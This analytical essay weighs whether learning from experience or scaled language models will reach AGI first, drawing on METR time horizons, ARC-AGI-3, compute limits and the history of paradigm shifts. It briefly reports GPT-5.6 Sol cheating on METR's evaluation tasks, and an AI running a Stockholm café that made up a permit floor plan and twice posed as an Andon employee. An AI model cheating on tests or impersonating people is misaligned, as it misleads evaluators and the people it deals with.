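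MuZero, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2020, had to learn the rules as well. Its network turns the current position or screen into a list of numbers, and a learned function predicts how an action will change that list. The network then predicts the reward, the value and the most promising next moves from the new list. It predicts only what it needs to choose an action, not what the screen will look like. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go, and beat previous programs on a set of 57 Atari games. For its best Atari results, it used 20 billion frames of each game, equal to more than ten years of continuous play.

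DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, gets more use out of each experience. It learns a world model from what it sees, then practises inside that model on imagined sequences 15 steps long. Using the same settings throughout, it learned more than 150 tasks. Its best-known result came in Minecraft, where a player must gather wood, make tools, and find and smelt iron before digging for diamonds. DreamerV3 was the first program to collect diamonds without human demonstrations or a curriculum of easier tasks. It had 100 million steps to do this, about 58 days of play at the game's normal speed. The researchers rewarded it for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond and made blocks quicker to break.

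MuZero appears to be a counterexample to Sutton's statement to Sequoia Capital that the field has no instance of a system learning a model and then planning with it. Sutton allowed that somebody might find one, and Javed immediately narrowed the claim to systems that plan with abstractions they discovered themselves. The narrower claim is easier to defend, because MuZero's model predicts the result of one action at a time and has no equivalent of a high-level action such as "go to the airport".

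Another weakness is that MuZero and DreamerV3 trained separately for each task. Patel relayed a question from the philosopher Toby Ord about whether reinforcement learning can teach only one thing at a time. Sutton answered that MuZero's designers hadn't been trying to build one agent for every game, and that a person also has only one world, in which chess and Atari are different situations. But he added that researchers have no good automatic methods for making what a network learns in one situation carry over well to others. Patel replied that language models had gone from failing at basic sums to solving Olympiad problems. Sutton responded that nobody knows what was in their training data, so nobody can tell how much they generalise. This is a reasonable scientific complaint, but his own approach still lacks the breadth that language models already have.

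### When reward is scarce

Critics of this tradition say that reinforcement learning from scratch has worked only where reward is easy to measure and a computer can simulate the experience. A chess program gets an exact result from every game, can start again after every mistake, and can always play an opponent of its own strength. Intellectual work rarely offers any of these advantages. Silver and Sutton accept this criticism of past agents. They write that such agents never got from simulators with precisely defined rewards to open-ended reality, and that this is why the field turned to human data.

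Silver and Sutton answer that an agent connected to the world will have no shortage of rewards, such as profit, exam results and energy consumption. But plentiful rewards can still be hard to learn from. One of their examples is a science agent that tries to reduce global warming and takes its reward from measurements of carbon dioxide. There is only one atmosphere, it changes slowly, and almost nothing the agent did in a year would show up in the measurements. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that physical experience, such as drug trials, takes time, and that this may slow AI's self-improvement.

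Sutton has a better answer to the problem of delayed reward. When Patel asked how an agent could learn to build a start-up if its only reward came ten years later, Sutton pointed to temporal difference learning. When a founder makes progress, the expected payoff rises, and that rise immediately rewards the step, as it does when a chess player captures a piece. This turns a distant reward into frequent feedback. But AlphaZero learned what a piece is worth from millions of finished games, whereas most founders see only a few companies through to the end and get much of their sense of what counts as progress from other people.

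Patel pressed this point by citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic involves so many steps that nobody could work them all out alone, so each generation has to begin by copying its elders. Sutton agreed with Henrich's account, but called copying a small addition to trial-and-error learning. He thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. That may be true of the learning algorithm. But if AGI means doing the range of human intellectual work, the algorithm is not enough, because squirrels have it and can't do that work. Pretraining on text supplies much of what they lack.

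The most promising reply is that an agent should build its own simulator. When an interviewer from Sequoia Capital told Javed that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build those simulations and keep correcting them whenever they failed to match the road. An agent that learned its world model from experience could find and fix the errors itself. Sutton added that any simulator engineers write will be tiny compared with the world, which includes other people's minds. DreamerV3 is the best evidence that a learned simulator can work, but its simulator had to be accurate for only 15 steps at a time. A model of a market or a scientific field would need to stay accurate for months.

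Byrnes instead replies that people manage without a simulator. In *Foom & Doom 1* he points out that the human brain's design must be simple enough to fit in the genome, and that people with that same design, unmodified, invented farming, computers and rockets. This is a strong argument that some algorithm can learn from a single lifetime's experience, but it gives no reason to think that researchers building on AlphaZero are close to finding it.

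### What the laboratories have taken up

According to Silver and Sutton, developers of language models neglected several ideas that had been central to reinforcement learning. Human raters replaced value functions, human text reduced the need for exploration, and reasoning in human language made world models and long-term planning seem less necessary. The developers have since brought back some of these ideas.

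They have gone furthest with rewards based on results. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A reward for code that passes its tests is grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense. Value functions have not returned to the same extent. GRPO, for example, has no value function and instead compares several attempts at the same problem.

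Search has returned too, in a looser form than AlphaZero's. Google's Deep Think and OpenAI's Pro models follow several lines of reasoning in parallel before they answer. AlphaProof is closer to AlphaZero, since it searches through possible proof steps while the Lean proof checker computes the result of each step. Like AlphaZero, it is given exact rules and doesn't need to learn them.

World models have mostly developed separately from the leading language models. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a person or an AI agent can move around in, at 24 frames a second. It keeps a scene consistent for a few minutes, and DeepMind has used these scenes to test its agents. Javed wants something close to this, a learned world in which agents can practise. But Genie learned from other people's video, and an agent that finds a mistake in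 its world can't correct it.

LeCun's research line has gone further towards planning. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025 while he was its chief AI scientist, learned from more than a million hours of video by the kind of abstract prediction that he recommends. Researchers then trained it on 62 hours of robot recordings to predict the results of a robot arm's movements. To move an object, the system predicts the results of many possible sequences of movements, compares each result with a picture of the goal, makes the first movement of the best sequence and then plans again. It did this in laboratories where it had never trained. The system plans with an explicit, learned world model, but it moves objects around a table and has no general ability to reason or write. LeCun has since left Meta to start a company that develops such models.

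As of late 2026, no frontier model is known to plan this way. A language model can write out a prediction of what an action will do, and it may well represent consequences inside its network, but it has no separate part that predicts the next state, scores it and learns from the error. The companies reveal little about their newest designs, so one of them could have built such a part without saying so. They have had little need for one in the areas where their models improved fastest. A coding agent, for example, can run a program to find out what it does, then undo any damage. A world model would matter much more for work in which a trial is slow or can't be undone, which includes most of running a company.

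At Oak Lab, a company named after the architecture in the Alberta plan, Sutton and Javed are trying to supply what is missing. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes the lab's algorithms as learning from experience in real time, without storing or replaying data. The lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Javed says today's hardware makes this impossible, since just holding that many weights in memory would probably use more than 20 watts, but he thinks it could become possible in five to ten years with the right algorithms.

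## The argument that scaled language models will get there first

Many people who expect AGI from language models think it will arrive before Oak Lab has the hardware it needs. They rarely set out their reasoning in full, but it comes to something like this:

1. The measured abilities of language models keep rising as developers add computation and training.
2. Engineering will close the gaps that remain.
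3. Language models will reach AGI before developers run short of chips, power or money.
4. No rival method yet does useful intellectual work.

The claim about rivals is necessary because steady progress by one method doesn't show how far another has to go.

### How fast measured ability is rising

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR hires skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI system then tries each task several times. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success, *p*, to the time *t* that the task takes a person:

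*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is called the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a system with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, and usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

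METR (2026) estimated in January that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, compared with 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 3.5 hours for GPT-5 and more than 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Time horizons had doubled every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

METR then found that a penalty in its fitting procedure had made every curve a little too shallow, which overstated the horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty in March cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026). After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes. Excluding publicly available tasks reduces it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did extremely well on a few published machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.

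By then the best models were becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, but The Decoder points out that only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long, and METR now warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable. It is also hard to time people on long tasks, and in January METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In June it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup. METR (2026) got a horizon of about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

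These problems are serious, but they can't explain away the trend. The horizon rose by a factor of about 200 between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so even if the latest figure were double the true value, the increase would still be about a hundredfold. The doubling time is a less robust estimate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks which take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks which take 2 minutes. A model that can do the 2-minute tasks will therefore soon do the 30-minute ones, and its horizon will rise sharply. Some of the rapid growth in 2024 probably came from models passing through this range.

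The later growth can't be explained that way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of 1 hour, was already past the easy part, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out about a year later. Going from 1 hour to 12 in that time means doubling roughly every 100 days, and even the lower figure of 7 hours 11 minutes means doubling every four months.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is broader than METR's tasks, combining about 40 benchmarks from many fields into one number. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The podcaster Rob Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the index has risen two to three times as fast since reasoning models appeared in September 2024 as it did before, though he notes that other analyses show a smaller acceleration. No score on the index corresponds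 to AGI, so it can show that models are improving steadily but not how far they are from AGI.

Neither measure shows by itself that computation caused the improvement, but Wiblin describes one piece of evidence that it did. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, Mythos Preview brought roughly six months' worth of progress in three months. Over the next two months the pace returned to normal. Mythos is a very large model, rumoured to be about five times the size of its predecessors, and Wiblin thinks its size alone may explain the jump. He admits he is relying on two data points.

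### The gaps that engineering has closed

In late 2025, many people in the industry thought language models needed continual learning or some other big design change before they could do substantial jobs. Two months later, programmers were letting Claude Opus 4.5 build whole applications on its own. Wiblin could find no progress on the supposed obstacles in those two months. As far as he could tell, more scaling and reinforcement learning had made each step reliable enough that a long series of steps usually worked.

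This counts against predictions that the obstacles would stop models from becoming useful. It counts less against Byrnes's view, because he never said that language models couldn't write applications. He doubts that they can work out something really unfamiliar, which the ARC-AGI-3 test comes closer to measuring.

Each environment in ARC-AGI-3 is a small turn-based game with no instructions. The player has to try actions, observe their effects, work out the goal and then reach it. The games don't depend on language or specialist knowledge, and people can solve all of them. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so a player that wins after many wasted actions scores low.

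*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, when the test was released in March. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two scores came from different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and manages the record of what has happened so far. The foundation uses the 62.7% from the Standard harness for comparisons because that harness treats every company's models alike. The other harness used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. The model's weights were the same in both, so the extra 37 points came from the software.

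Language models went from almost complete failure on ARC-AGI-3 to a perfect score in six months without needing a new learning algorithm, so people who expect them to reach AGI can fairly say that engineering closed this gap. But the games are small, with few rules and ordinary ideas such as objects and movement, and a player can learn one within a single context. The test therefore measures how quickly a model can learn something, but not whether it can keep what it learned or build a second new idea on the first. Byrnes's linear algebra example is about those two abilities, so ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test his prediction about them.

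### Reliability and messy work

A 50% chance of success is too low for most jobs, and LeCun's point about accumulating errors applies to any long project where nobody catches the mistakes. METR also reports an 80% horizon, *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which is much shorter than the 50% horizon because β is small for current models. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was somewhat over an hour, compared with 12 hours at 50%. The two horizons have grown about equally fast, so if the trend continues, reaching a given task length at 80% reliability will take only a few more doublings than reaching it at 50%.

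Letting a model retry a task helps less than one might expect. Wiblin reports a rule of thumb from METR that, among tasks at a model's 50% horizon, the model always succeeds at about a third, sometimes succeeds at another third and never succeeds at the rest. More attempts help only with the middle group, and only if there is a way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

Unlike most jobs, all of METR's original tasks have clear instructions and can be scored by a program. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a real research task can be before the success rate falls below 80%. He gets about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for vague requests and faulty tools. Extending METR's trend using the Epoch index would give estimates roughly 33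 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

Naam had gone further in September, when he read OpenAI's first set of these data as showing no improvement in early 2026. That reading is now hard to defend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI had revised its method by then, and researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so neither data set cleanly measures the models. Naam now claims that the 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This is compatible with OpenAI's figures, which cover longer tasks and success rates below 80%.

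The success rate also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Google and OpenAI staff are unusually keen and skilled users, so success rates might be lower in an ordinary office.

Loosely defined tasks are harder still for language models. Wiblin compares GDPval, a set of well-defined office tasks from 44 professions, with Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model gets $500 and a vending machine to run. On GDPval, AI graders now prefer the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. On Vending-Bench 2, the best models finish with about $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier, but the designers think a good human player would make over $60,000.

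The nearest thing to Byrnes's test of founding a company is a café in Stockholm where the firm Andon Labs put an AI in charge. The AI hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband. It also made up a floor plan for a permit application, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no way to cook them, and twice posed as an Andon employee while trying to get an alcohol licence. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Most new cafés fail, so the loss proves little, but a human manager who behaved like this would soon be fired.

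METR has begun to test judgement directly. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially and adds much longer, more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

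If training on tasks with checkable answers also improves work that has none, more of the same reinforcement learning may eventually produce a competent café manager. Otherwise, models could become superhuman programmers and remain mediocre at running anything. Wiblin regards this question as one of the main unresolved disagreements about when AGI will come, and he knows of no published measurement that would settle it. The café and the vending machine show that models are behind on messy work, but not whether the gap is growing or shrinking, because nobody has a common scale for the two kinds of task.

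### Whether chips, power and money last long enough

Suppose AGI required a system that could do a project that takes one person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether any task length corresponds to AGI. A 16-hour horizon in the spring of 2026 would have to double seven times to reach that length. If it doubled every four months, it would reach 2,000 hours in the second half of 2028. At the older pace of one doubling every 196 days, it would take until around the start of 2030.

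Naam's figure gives a much later date. Going from 16 minutes in October 2026 to 2,000 hours takes almost 13 doublings, which would last until early 2031 at the faster pace and until 2033 at the slower one. Part of the gap is because Naam requires 80% success, and most of the rest is because test tasks differ from real ones.

It matters which starting point is right because the supply of computation may stop growing so fast around 2030. Wiblin says the world's available AI computing power has been tripling every year, while the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. The industry has kept growing partly by taking manufacturing capacity from phones, games and ordinary computers. AI could grow fivefold this way if it used a fifth of total capacity, but by at most another quarter once it used four fifths. Wiblin expects AI to use a huge share of all chips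 and memory by 2030, after which he thinks progress will probably slow unless something new turns up.

There are already signs that AI chips are scarce. The price of renting Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, even though much better chips were on sale. This suggests that customers find AI worth paying for, and strong demand makes it easier for companies to borrow and invest, so money may not run out first. New power stations and grid connections, meanwhile, take years to build.

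Toby Ord expects the slowdown earlier. In a 2026 discussion of his series on AI and computing on the Effective Altruism Forum, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, also argues that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending.

If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a training budget, a company can spend 30 times as much on it while raising the total budget by only 29%. If it already uses half, spending ten times as much on it makes the total budget five and a half times as large. xAI says its training had already reached that half share with Grok 4 in 2025. The easy expansion of reinforcement learning may therefore be nearly over, and some of the rapid progress since 2024 may have depended on it.

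METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computation or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident in this conclusion and its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the study. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, largely because AI was helping with the research, and it was sure that faster growth in computation wasn't the cause. If AI's help with research continues to grow, it could make up for some of the lost scaling.

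Companies could also let models think for longer on important work. Wiblin cites an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that an AI's successful attempts at METR's tasks cost about 3% of what a person would cost. A model could therefore think about 30 times longer and still cost no more than a human. This would improve performance only once, and by an uncertain amount.

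Scarcity wouldn't stop language models from improving. But if they were still well short of AGI in 2030, each doubling might take longer than the last, giving a rival method more time to catch up. Language models have the best chance of reaching AGI first if the gap between their performance on tests and in real work is small or closes within the next few years.

### The absence of a working rival

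Companies earn tens of billions of dollars a year from language models, while the systems described in the previous section play games or move objects around a table. Present results strongly favor language models.

Byrnes thinks present results are a poor guide, because he expects a brain-like method to seem unimportant until shortly before it becomes extremely powerful. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that once such a system does anything impressive, researchers might need only 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence. His reason is that a learning algorithm missing an essential part may do almost nothing useful, and adding that part could let it learn nearly everything.

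If he is right, the uselessness of brain-like systems is weak evidence that success is far off, because they would look the same whether they were one year from success or thirty. But he also can't point to early results as a sign that success is near, since on his account there wouldn't be any.

The history of language models also makes a sudden arrival seem less likely. In METR's series, which goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, the length of task that models could do grew from seconds to hours in small, measurable steps. Reinforcement learning from scratch also progressed visibly for decades, from backgammon to chess, Go and Minecraft. Byrnes could answer that neither was the algorithm he has in mind, and that game-playing programs did improve abruptly once their designers had the right method. AlphaZero is an example, but it built on decades of published work, and specialists already knew that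 game playing was advancing quickly.

The absence of a rival to language models is better evidence about the next year or two than about the next ten years. A method that becomes useful in 2027 probably already exists in some laboratory, and researchers have a fair chance of noticing it, but one that becomes useful in 2035 might depend on an idea that nobody has had yet.

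## How fast new methods have replaced old ones in machine learning

Past replacements are the main evidence about how soon a serious rival to language models could appear. Since 2010, the leading method has changed in several fields of machine learning. Each change began with a wait between the early idea and its first clear win over the established method, followed by a takeover that lasted until most of the field used the new method.

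### Five methods that took over

Image recognition has the best records because researchers held an annual contest from 2010. Every team trained its program on the same 1.2 million labelled photographs, and the program then sorted new ones into 1,000 classes. It could make five guesses per photograph and was wrong only if none matched the label. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that the winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. Those programs used image features that researchers had designed by hand. In 2012, three people from the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network that learned its own features. Its error rate was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used the older approach. The vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep networks, and almost all did in 2014. By 2015 the winner's error rate was 3.57%, below the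 roughly 5% that *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives for a trained human.

The Toronto network was large for its time. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports that it had 60 million weights. But its design dated back to at least 1989, when LeCun trained a network of the same type to read handwritten digits. Building the larger network required a big enough collection of labelled photographs and fast graphics cards, and the Toronto team used two gaming cards.

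The established method in speech recognition scored each short slice of sound with Gaussian mixtures, which are statistical models of each speech sound. Researchers had tried small neural networks for this job since about 1990, and interest in deeper networks revived once researchers found a way to train them in stages (Dahl et al., 2011, *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for LVSR*). Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, then cut the share of words transcribed wrongly in recorded phone calls from 27.4% to 18.5%. Most systems still used Gaussian mixtures when Hinton, Deng and colleagues surveyed the field in November 2012 in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, but the big companies switched at around that time.

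In machine translation, neural networks replaced systems that stitched together translations of short phrases. Spanish researchers had trained small networks on toy translation problems in 1997. In 2014, a Google team's neural system scored 34.8 on English to French, against 33.3 for a phrase-based system, on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. Google Translate began switching to neural networks in late 2016. These were recurrent networks, and they soon lost their lead to the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. It scored 28.4 on English to German, against 26.4 for the best earlier system. The transformer relied entirely on attention, a way of looking back at relevant words that had been added to recurrent translators in 2014.

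Chess engines choose moves by searching ahead and evaluating the positions they reach. For decades, programmers wrote the evaluation formula by hand. In 1995, a program called NeuroChess used a neural network instead, without much success. In December 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which also used a neural network, played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest, though critics complained about the settings DeepMind had chosen for Stockfish. Stockfish adopted a small neural network in September 2020.

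The table also includes three methods that did not replace older ones. The dates when methods became the default are judgments, and someone else might place them a year or so earlier or later.

| Method | Early example | First clear win | Default by | Wait | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks in image recognition | 1989 | 2012, 16.4% error against 26.2% | 2013 | 23 years | 1 year |
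| Neural networks in speech recognition | About 1990 | 2011, 18.5% error against 27.4% | About 2013 | About 20 years | About 2 years |
| Neural machine translation | 1997 | 2014, 34.8 BLEU against 33.3 | 2016 | 17 years | 2 years |
| Transformers over recurrent networks | 2014 | 2017, 28.4 BLEU against 26.4 | About 2019 | 3 years | About 2 years |
| Neural evaluation in chess | 1995 | 2017, 28 wins and no losses | 2020 | 22 years | 3 years |
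| Capsule networks | 2011 | 2017, only on overlapping digits | Never | 6 years | Stalled |
| Spiking networks | 1997 | None on a mainstream task | Never | 29 years so far | None |
| State-space models | 2021 | 2021, on tests with very long inputs | Never | Under a year | Absorbed |

Several new methods replaced only part of the old system. Speech recognition systems switched from Gaussian mixtures to neural networks for scoring sounds but kept the hidden Markov models that tracked how sounds follow one another. Stockfish adopted a neural network to evaluate positions but kept its search. In 2020, Google Translate paired a transformer that processed the source sentence with a recurrent network that generated the translation. If this pattern holds, the first successful brain-like component could well be part of a language-model system.

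### Methods that stalled

Capsule networks represent an object as a group of units that record its position and orientation as well as its presence. Geoffrey Hinton, who was also on the Toronto team, had argued for the idea for years. In 2017 he and two colleagues showed that a capsule network could separate overlapping handwritten digits better than a standard network. But on a common test with small colour photographs, its error rate was 10.6%, while the best standard networks had error rates below 4%. Capsules also needed a lot of computation, and nobody made them competitive on large collections of images, so they didn't replace standard networks despite Hinton's reputation and the result on digits.

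Spiking networks are more like the brain than ordinary neural networks are, since their units communicate by brief pulses as neurons do. They can save a lot of power on specialized chips, but they haven't replaced ordinary networks on any task that most developers care about.

State-space models compress everything they have read into a running summary of fixed size, which reduces the computation needed for long inputs. The best-known version, Mamba, is one of the designs that have roughly matched the transformer. Within about three years, developers were combining state-space models with transformers rather than replacing transformers. AI21 in 2024 and IBM in 2025 released language models that mix state-space and transformer layers.

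Even with these three included, the table overstates how often new methods succeed, because most proposed methods never become well known enough to be listed as failures. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes mentions probabilistic programming, in which a programmer writes a statistical model and the computer works out its unknown quantities. It beats a few benchmarks and has a few commercial uses, but gets little attention. Byrnes expects a brain-like method to look just as obscure until late. An obscure method can still succeed, though nearly all of them fail.

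### Why the wait matters more than the takeover

Five of the methods took over, each within one to three years, after waits of 3 to 23 years. Spiking networks still haven't taken over after 29 years. Nearly all the uncertainty about when a brain-like method would take over is therefore about how long the wait would be. Brain-like AGI could also come first without the method taking over, if a small group built it while everybody else still used language models.

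The time between a method's first win and AGI therefore matters too. No method has yet reached AGI by the definition used here. Transformers had their first win in 2017 and still had not reached it nine years later. Byrnes expects a brain-like method to be much faster, taking at most two years, and possibly no time at all, to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence. He points out that it took only five years to get from the first large language models in 2018 to GPT-4, and that much of this time went on building data centres and training a workforce, which a brain-like method wouldn't need. He also argues that if a system can't get its abilities from human text, most of the hard work has to be done before it impresses anyone.

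A commenter on his post disagrees, noting that game-playing programs took many years to get through the range of human ability in chess and Go. A chess program first earned a master's rating in 1983, and the world champion didn't lose a match to one until 1997. The commenter also expects people to combine an early, inefficient version of the new method with language models and run it on huge clusters long before it can run on a gaming graphics card. If that's right, a brain-like method would need years after its first win to replace language models, which would keep improving during that time.

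The waits for past methods are a poor guide to how long a brain-like method will take to arrive. The idea behind modern image recognition was known before there was enough data and hardware to make it work. Byrnes believes that the hardware for a brain-like method already exists and that researchers are still missing the idea. They could find it at any time, or not for decades. He acknowledges that very profitable technologies rarely arrive suddenly, many years after they became possible, but lists wheeled suitcases and the original Bitcoin among the exceptions. He also compares the problem to the Riemann hypothesis, which may have an elegant proof that nobody has found despite a million-dollar prize.

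### Alexander's estimate

In an essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander responds to people who think AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He estimates when the next major advance will arrive using Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that what has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so he expects the next advance of that size in about nine more years. He dates deep learning from 2010, which gives about sixteen years for an advance as large as deep learning. He also gives a 25% chance of an advance as large as the transformer within three years, and the same chance of one as large as deep learning within five.

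He doesn't print a formula, but his figures fit a simple one. Suppose that the present is a random moment in a paradigm's life. If it has lasted *T* years and has *t* years left, the share of its life already over is *T*/(*T* + *t*). A random moment is equally likely to fall anywhere, so the chance that less than, say, 60% of the life is over is 60%. The paradigm will last more than another *t* years only if the share already over is below *T*/(*T* + *t*), and the chance of that is *T*/(*T* + *t*) too. The chance of a successor within *t* years is therefore

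1 − *T*/(*T* + *t*) = *t*/(*T* + *t*)

With *T* = 9 and *t* = 3, this is 3/12, or 25%. With *T* = 16 and *t* = 5, it is 5/21, or 24%. His companion essay, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, gives a 22% chance that the seven-year trend of rapid AI progress will end within two years, which matches the formula's result of 2/9.

The formula makes the median time remaining equal to the present age. If the average time remaining equals the present age instead, the chances of replacement are higher. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on signals from alien civilisations, derives the distribution of lifetimes in which the average time remaining is proportional to present age. When the two are equal, the chance of an ending within *t* years is 1 − (*T*/(*T* + *t*))², where *T* is the present age. For the transformer, that is 44% within three years. Alexander uses both the median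 and the average wording, and using the average nearly doubles his figure.

A bigger problem is whether the rule is valid. In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used it to predict, with 50% confidence, that the eight-year-old Berlin Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. But Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, points out that the rule also gives a woman at her 50th birthday party an even chance of living past 100. The rule fails there because people know how long humans live. Caves argues that one should start from what is known about how long such things last and rule out any lifetime shorter than the present age. This agrees with Gott's rule only if nothing is known about a typical lifetime. Alexander accepts much of this, since he recommends Lindy's law for conditions of "true ignorance". It is unclear how ignorant anyone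 is about the next paradigm, since people can study neuroscience and the rival methods already in development.

### Testing the rule on past cases

One test of the 25% forecast is to check, for each year of a finished paradigm's history, whether a successor arrived within *T*/3 years, where *T* is the paradigm's age that year. The forecast always passes this test, because a successor arrives within *T*/3 years exactly when the paradigm is in the last quarter of its life, and every paradigm spends a quarter of its life there. *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) makes the general point that the rule holds across a population of things whose ages nobody knows. It doesn't follow that the rule works for one whose age is known.

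A proper test counts how many methods that had led for nine years lost their lead within the next three. Hand-designed image features had led for about 13 years by 2012. Gaussian mixtures led in speech recognition for about 25 years, phrase-based translation led for 11, and handwritten chess evaluation led for about 60. Recurrent translators led for only three years, so they don't count. Of the other four, only phrase-based translation lost its lead within 12 years. That is exactly 25%, but the sample is only four methods, and including one still in use, such as backpropagation, would lower the figure. The lifetimes range from 3 to 60 years, so paradigms don't seem to have a typical length, and the rule is least misleading when that is true.

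The choice of milestone matters more. The essay *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* raises the question of how to define the thing whose age is being measured. The formula's results for each advance on Alexander's list are below.

| Last advance of comparable size | Age in 2026 | Years until a 25% chance | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long chains of reasoning (2024) | 2 | 0.7 | 71% |
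| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 1.3 | 56% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 | 36% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 | 24% |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 | 20 | 8% |
| Neural networks (1950s) | About 70 | About 23 | About 7% |

Alexander's argument works well against someone like LeCun, who wants to keep deep learning and replace language models, but much less well against Byrnes, whose favourite category is near the bottom of the table. If brain-like AGI needs an advance as fundamental as the first neural networks, the formula gives it about a 7% chance in five years. Byrnes expects it sooner than the formula implies, so he must think either that the missing idea is less fundamental than its place in the table suggests or that the formula doesn't apply.

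Alexander thinks the rule is too cautious, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate and AI will soon help with the research. The dates on his list get closer together, but people remember recent advances better than old ones, and in 2060 perhaps nobody will list 2022 and 2024 as separate landmarks.

The formula also counts every successor, whether or not it resembles a brain. A new kind of network that still learned by predicting text would count, but language models would still be the leading approach. So the chance of a brain-like successor must be lower than the figures in the table, and the chance of one that can reach AGI is lower still. There may also be no successor. Alexander's own example is the airspeed record, which rose with several generations of engine until nobody had a good enough reason to pay for the next one.

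### A stronger incumbent

None of the new methods in the table had to replace anything as capable or well funded as today's language models. The image contest had attracted only 21 teams in the three years up to 2012. The Toronto team won it by sorting photographs better than a few academic groups, using two gaming graphics cards. Language models can do thousands of things, and their makers have far more money and chips than the developers of any earlier dominant method. Byrnes concedes that language models can do a lot, and he expects a new paradigm to struggle for attention and revenue until it does something they can't.

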